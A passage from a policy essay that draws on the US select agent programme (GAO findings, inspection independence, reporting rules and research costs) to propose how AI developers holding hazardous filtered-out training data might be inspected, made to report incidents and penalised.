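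That year CDC also disclosed that its flu laboratory had accidentally sent the agriculture department a sample contaminated with dangerous bird flu. The recipients told the flu laboratory in May, but CDC's director didn't hear about it until July. In 2016 GAO found that senior officials at four of eight departments with high-security laboratories did not routinely receive reports of incidents, usually because no rule required it. The agriculture department has since required its laboratories to report incidents to senior officials within two business days. The Defense Department agreed to send its leaders the results of inspections at laboratories outside the select agent programme, but by September 2021 it had not made this a requirement and planned no further action.

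An AI company could fail to tell the regulator about a stolen file if an engineer closed the report as a routine security ticket. The rule should therefore name the executive who must be told of each incident, and make that person accountable for telling the regulator.

### Independence and risk

The two agencies that run the select agent programme, CDC and the agriculture department's inspection service, APHIS, also own laboratories that it regulates. GAO concluded in 2017 that the programme was therefore not independent. The agencies had agreed that neither would lead inspections of its own laboratories, but APHIS later led at least three inspections of laboratories in its own department. Its officials said they had overlooked a change to the agreement. The programme had also referred various laboratories for possible penalties after they failed to kill a pathogen properly, but it did not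 refer the health department's laboratories for two such incidents in 2014. However, the health department's inspector general told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in 2015 that CDC had been referred for violations more often than any other entity.

GAO's other main criticism was that inspectors might not be looking at the most dangerous activities. They spent a lot of time counting vials and comparing records, even checking that a "Rob" in one document was the "Robert" in another. Experts told GAO that counting vials does little to prevent the theft of organisms that a thief can regrow. Some thought the programme had neglected whether laboratory procedures worked, and that this had contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. Programme officials replied that Congress had created the programme to prevent terrorism, and that checking a lock is much easier than checking whether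 someone works safely.

According to GAO, the programme has since carried out all 11 of GAO's recommendations. Under a procedure adopted in December 2017, APHIS leads inspections of CDC's laboratories and CDC leads inspections of APHIS's, and both agencies confirm this before and after each visit. An outside review in 2019 made eight further suggestions. The programme now decides which laboratories to inspect by scoring each one on its size, its agents and its past violations.

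Two agencies that inspect each other still have a reason to be lenient, because each knows the other will later inspect it. The scoring system also favors laboratories that hide their accidents. Their records look good, as Texas A&M's might have in 2006, so they attract less attention than laboratories that admit accidents.

Representative Morgan Griffith, who chaired the 2017 hearing, described a cycle of accident, outrage and short-term reform as "Wash, rinse, repeat." The changes since then have lasted longer than the reforms he described, but they followed the same accidents.

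### What the rules cost research

The main attempt to measure how the select agent rules affected research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010). It counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the 2002 law, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that isn't a select agent.

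After 2002, more scientists published more papers on both select agents, newcomers joined the field faster, and more institutions worked together. The work didn't become concentrated in a few large centres, although some people had expected it to. But authors left the field faster than in *Klebsiella* research, and the number of papers per million dollars of US funding fell by a factor of two to five.

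That fall in papers per dollar is hard to interpret, because the government greatly increased funding after the anthrax letters. If funding for a field rises tenfold and the number of papers triples, papers per dollar fall by 70%, even without any new rules. Some of the new money paid for buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers, and grants take years to lead to publications. The study is good evidence that research on these two agents became more expensive, but only weak evidence of how much of the increase came from regulation. It is also evidence against the fear that the rules would drive scientists away altogether.

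Another possible sign of burden is that 105 entities gave up their registration between 2015 and 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program gives reasons only for the three that left in 2024, two companies and an academic institution, all of which said they no longer needed to possess or work with select agents. A laboratory might say this because its project had ended or because the rules had made the project not worth continuing, and no published information shows which was the case. Numbers for later years will be even harder to interpret, because the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) removed five agents in January 2025, including the three species of *Brucella*. Some laboratories will therefore leave because the rules no longer apply to them.

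The evidence of delay is more direct. One laboratory told GAO that it had lost a grant because the programme took more than a year to approve a change to its registration. Laboratories need approval for many changes. The programme approved 960 in 2024, and 551 of them altered the description of a research project or its attachments. New applicants can also wait years. Two applications from 2019 were still pending at the start of 2024. The programme approved one that year, and the other applicant gave up.

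### What AI developers would have to report

The select agent rules already require staff to tell the official responsible for the laboratory if they lose a computer or drive with information that someone could use to gain access to the agents. The rules require the laboratory to tell the government only if an agent itself is missing or has escaped.

A rule for hazardous datasets could adapt the categories of theft, loss and release. Theft would mean copying a dataset without permission. Loss would mean that the developer couldn't account for a registered copy, such as one on a missing drive or one that a contractor can't show it deleted. Release would become exposure, meaning that people without approval could have opened the data, whether or not anyone did. The storage link that Microsoft's researchers accidentally published would count. If the rule required proof that an outsider had read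 the files, a company with poor logs would have less to report than one with good logs.

The rule would also need to filter out clerical errors, which caused almost all the select agent losses in 2024. A developer could have two working days to resolve an inventory mismatch before it counted as a loss. Developers would have to report suspected thefts and exposures of the most hazardous data the same day, whereas New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days for other incidents. For less hazardous data, an inventory count every three months would be enough.

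The first report should give the dataset's inventory number, hazard tier and size, the systems involved and the period of exposure. It shouldn't describe the contents, because a regulator's file of such descriptions would be useful to a thief. Recovering the material means little for data, since finding one copy doesn't show that no others exist.

A fast report matters only if someone can act on it. After a pathogen escapes, doctors can treat the people exposed. After the theft of a list of unfixed software flaws, the developer can warn the software's maintainers, and every hour helps. If someone stole unpublished data on a particular virus, companies that make DNA to order could watch for suspicious orders. There is less to do about a stolen collection of public web pages. Prompt reports would also help when the weakness lies with a shared supplier, as in the LiteLLM attack, because other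 developers using the same software could check their own systems.

The large share of release reports from unregistered laboratories suggests that the duty to report should fall on whoever discovers the problem. A labelling firm that found a developer's protocols on an unsecured server would have to tell the regulator as well as its customer, because otherwise the customer would decide whether the government heard about it.

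### Inspectors without a stake in the company

AI developers would need outside inspectors who understand their systems and don't depend on the companies they inspect. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of the two government institutes that tested Kimi K3, has the technical knowledge. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to help American companies succeed, and other parts of the government buy those companies' models.

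The US Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics said it couldn't do both, and in 1974 Congress moved regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which inspects laboratories that handle pathogens, is also separate from the laboratories it regulates. It has its own board, with members from industry and trade unions, and according to GAO it controls its own budget and staffing plans. A different office handles the security of the most dangerous pathogens.

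A small independent regulator would probably be affordable. In 2016 the select agent programme cost about $26.5 million for 276 laboratories, or $96,000 each. If AI developers cost five times as much to inspect, inspecting 20 of them would cost less than $10 million a year. Staffing would be the harder problem. The select agent programme struggled to hire and keep inspectors, some of whom travelled for more than half their working time, and AI companies pay security engineers far more than the government does. Some inspectors would come from the companies and hope to return, so the regulator should at least keep them from inspecting former employers for a few years.

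If compulsory fees funded the regulator, and it could spend them without an annual vote, it would avoid interruptions like the one in 2025. Companies would be paying their own regulator, but they would have less influence over it than over an auditor they hire, because they couldn't replace it or refuse to pay.

Select agent inspectors mostly start from a laboratory's records and check that the stocks match. Inspectors of datasets would do better to start from the computer systems. An inspector could choose ten large jobs from a computing cluster's logs, find out which files each job read, and ask to see the inventory entries for any hazardous files. This would reveal unregistered copies, even ones the developer had forgotten. The inspector could also try to copy a harmless decoy file out of the secure store and measure how long the company took to notice.

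Inspectors can do all of this without reading the hazardous data. The power to copy any record is sensible for paper inventories but would be dangerous if it covered the datasets themselves. Inspectors should examine the datasets on the developer's own machines and take away only their notes.

### How far voluntary audits go

Technology companies already hire auditors to check their security. The common standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, give customers some assurance that a company follows its own procedures, but the company decides which systems the audit covers. An AI developer could truthfully advertise a clean audit of the service its customers use even if the auditor never saw the research cluster that holds its filtered-out documents. Certified systems can also be breached. The CIA's DevLAN network had a valid certification when someone stole the agency's hacking tools from it.

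Voluntary inspection can achieve more when outside pressure backs it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates each plant using teams of experienced staff from other plants. The results are confidential, which makes plant workers more willing to be frank. Companies take the evaluations seriously partly because they affect insurance premiums and partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant.

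AI developers could do something similar, and their engineers would understand one another's storage systems better than most government inspectors would. But they compete much more directly than power companies do, so they would be reluctant to let a rival's staff inspect them. A shared team of permanent inspectors would suit them better. Without the backing of a regulator or insurer, though, the team could do little about a company that ignored its findings or left the scheme.

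A voluntary audit is worth having even before any law exists, because it would show how long an inspection takes and which controls fail most often. To be useful, the audit should cover every system that holds hazardous data, and the company should publish the scope, the date and the number of serious findings, but not the details of those findings.

### Penalties

A $500,000 fine is serious for a university laboratory, but it is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The EU's AI Act instead allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, so the maximum fine rises with the company's size.

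Large fines also give companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose an incident carries a $10 million fine and has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered if the company doesn't report it. Reporting it would cost $10 million, while keeping quiet would cost $1 million on average. If the fine were $500,000 for a promptly reported incident and $50 million for a concealed one, keeping quiet would cost $5 million on average, ten times as much as reporting. Congress should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and protect and perhaps pay employees who reveal it.

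When the CDC stopped Texas A&M's research, the university had to leave its laboratories idle, but a developer ordered to seal an old filtered-out corpus might lose nothing it was using. The order would then protect the public without much deterring the company. Sealing the answer keys to the company's safety tests would deter it more, because it might need them to release a new model, but could also lead it to release the model with weaker tests. A regulator should be able to move such tests to a secure outside facility, where the company could still run them under supervision.

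### Small developers, academics and filter builders

The cost of compliance doesn't shrink much for smaller organisations. Suppose a secure store, its records and its inspections take half of one engineer's time, and that this half costs $150,000 a year. A large AI company could easily afford it. The computing for the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built cost about $11,500, so a similar academic project would spend about 13 times as much on guarding the removed documents for a year as on the computing to find them.

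A rule that applied only to developers who filter would in effect penalize a safety measure, and some groups would respond by not filtering at all. It would first burden researchers like O'Brien and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues, who withheld the data they had removed even though no law required it.

Exempting every small organisation, as California's revenue threshold does, would avoid this but would also miss a small company that held unpublished measurements of what makes a virus spread. The select agent rules for diagnostic laboratories offer a better approach. A hospital laboratory doesn't need to register in advance in case a patient has plague. If it identifies the bacterium, it must notify the programme and then destroy the sample, transfer it to a registered laboratory, or register to keep it. The programme received 1,484 reports of identified agents in 2024, including many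 from laboratories already registered.

A developer that runs a filter is in much the same position, since it doesn't know which documents are hazardous until the filter finds them. It could have 30 days to delete the documents it removes, send them to a registered store, or register as a holder. A team that only wanted a cleaner training set would delete them and have almost no paperwork. A university group that wanted to study them could use a store run by a larger institution and share the cost of security.

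Teams that build filters also need to try many versions quickly. If they had to get approval for each new classifier or sample, as laboratories do when they change a research project, they might wait months to fix a known weakness. The regulator could instead approve the secure store once and let the team work freely inside it, with automatic logs of each new file. The developer would need new approval only to bring in a more hazardous kind of data or to send data out of the store.
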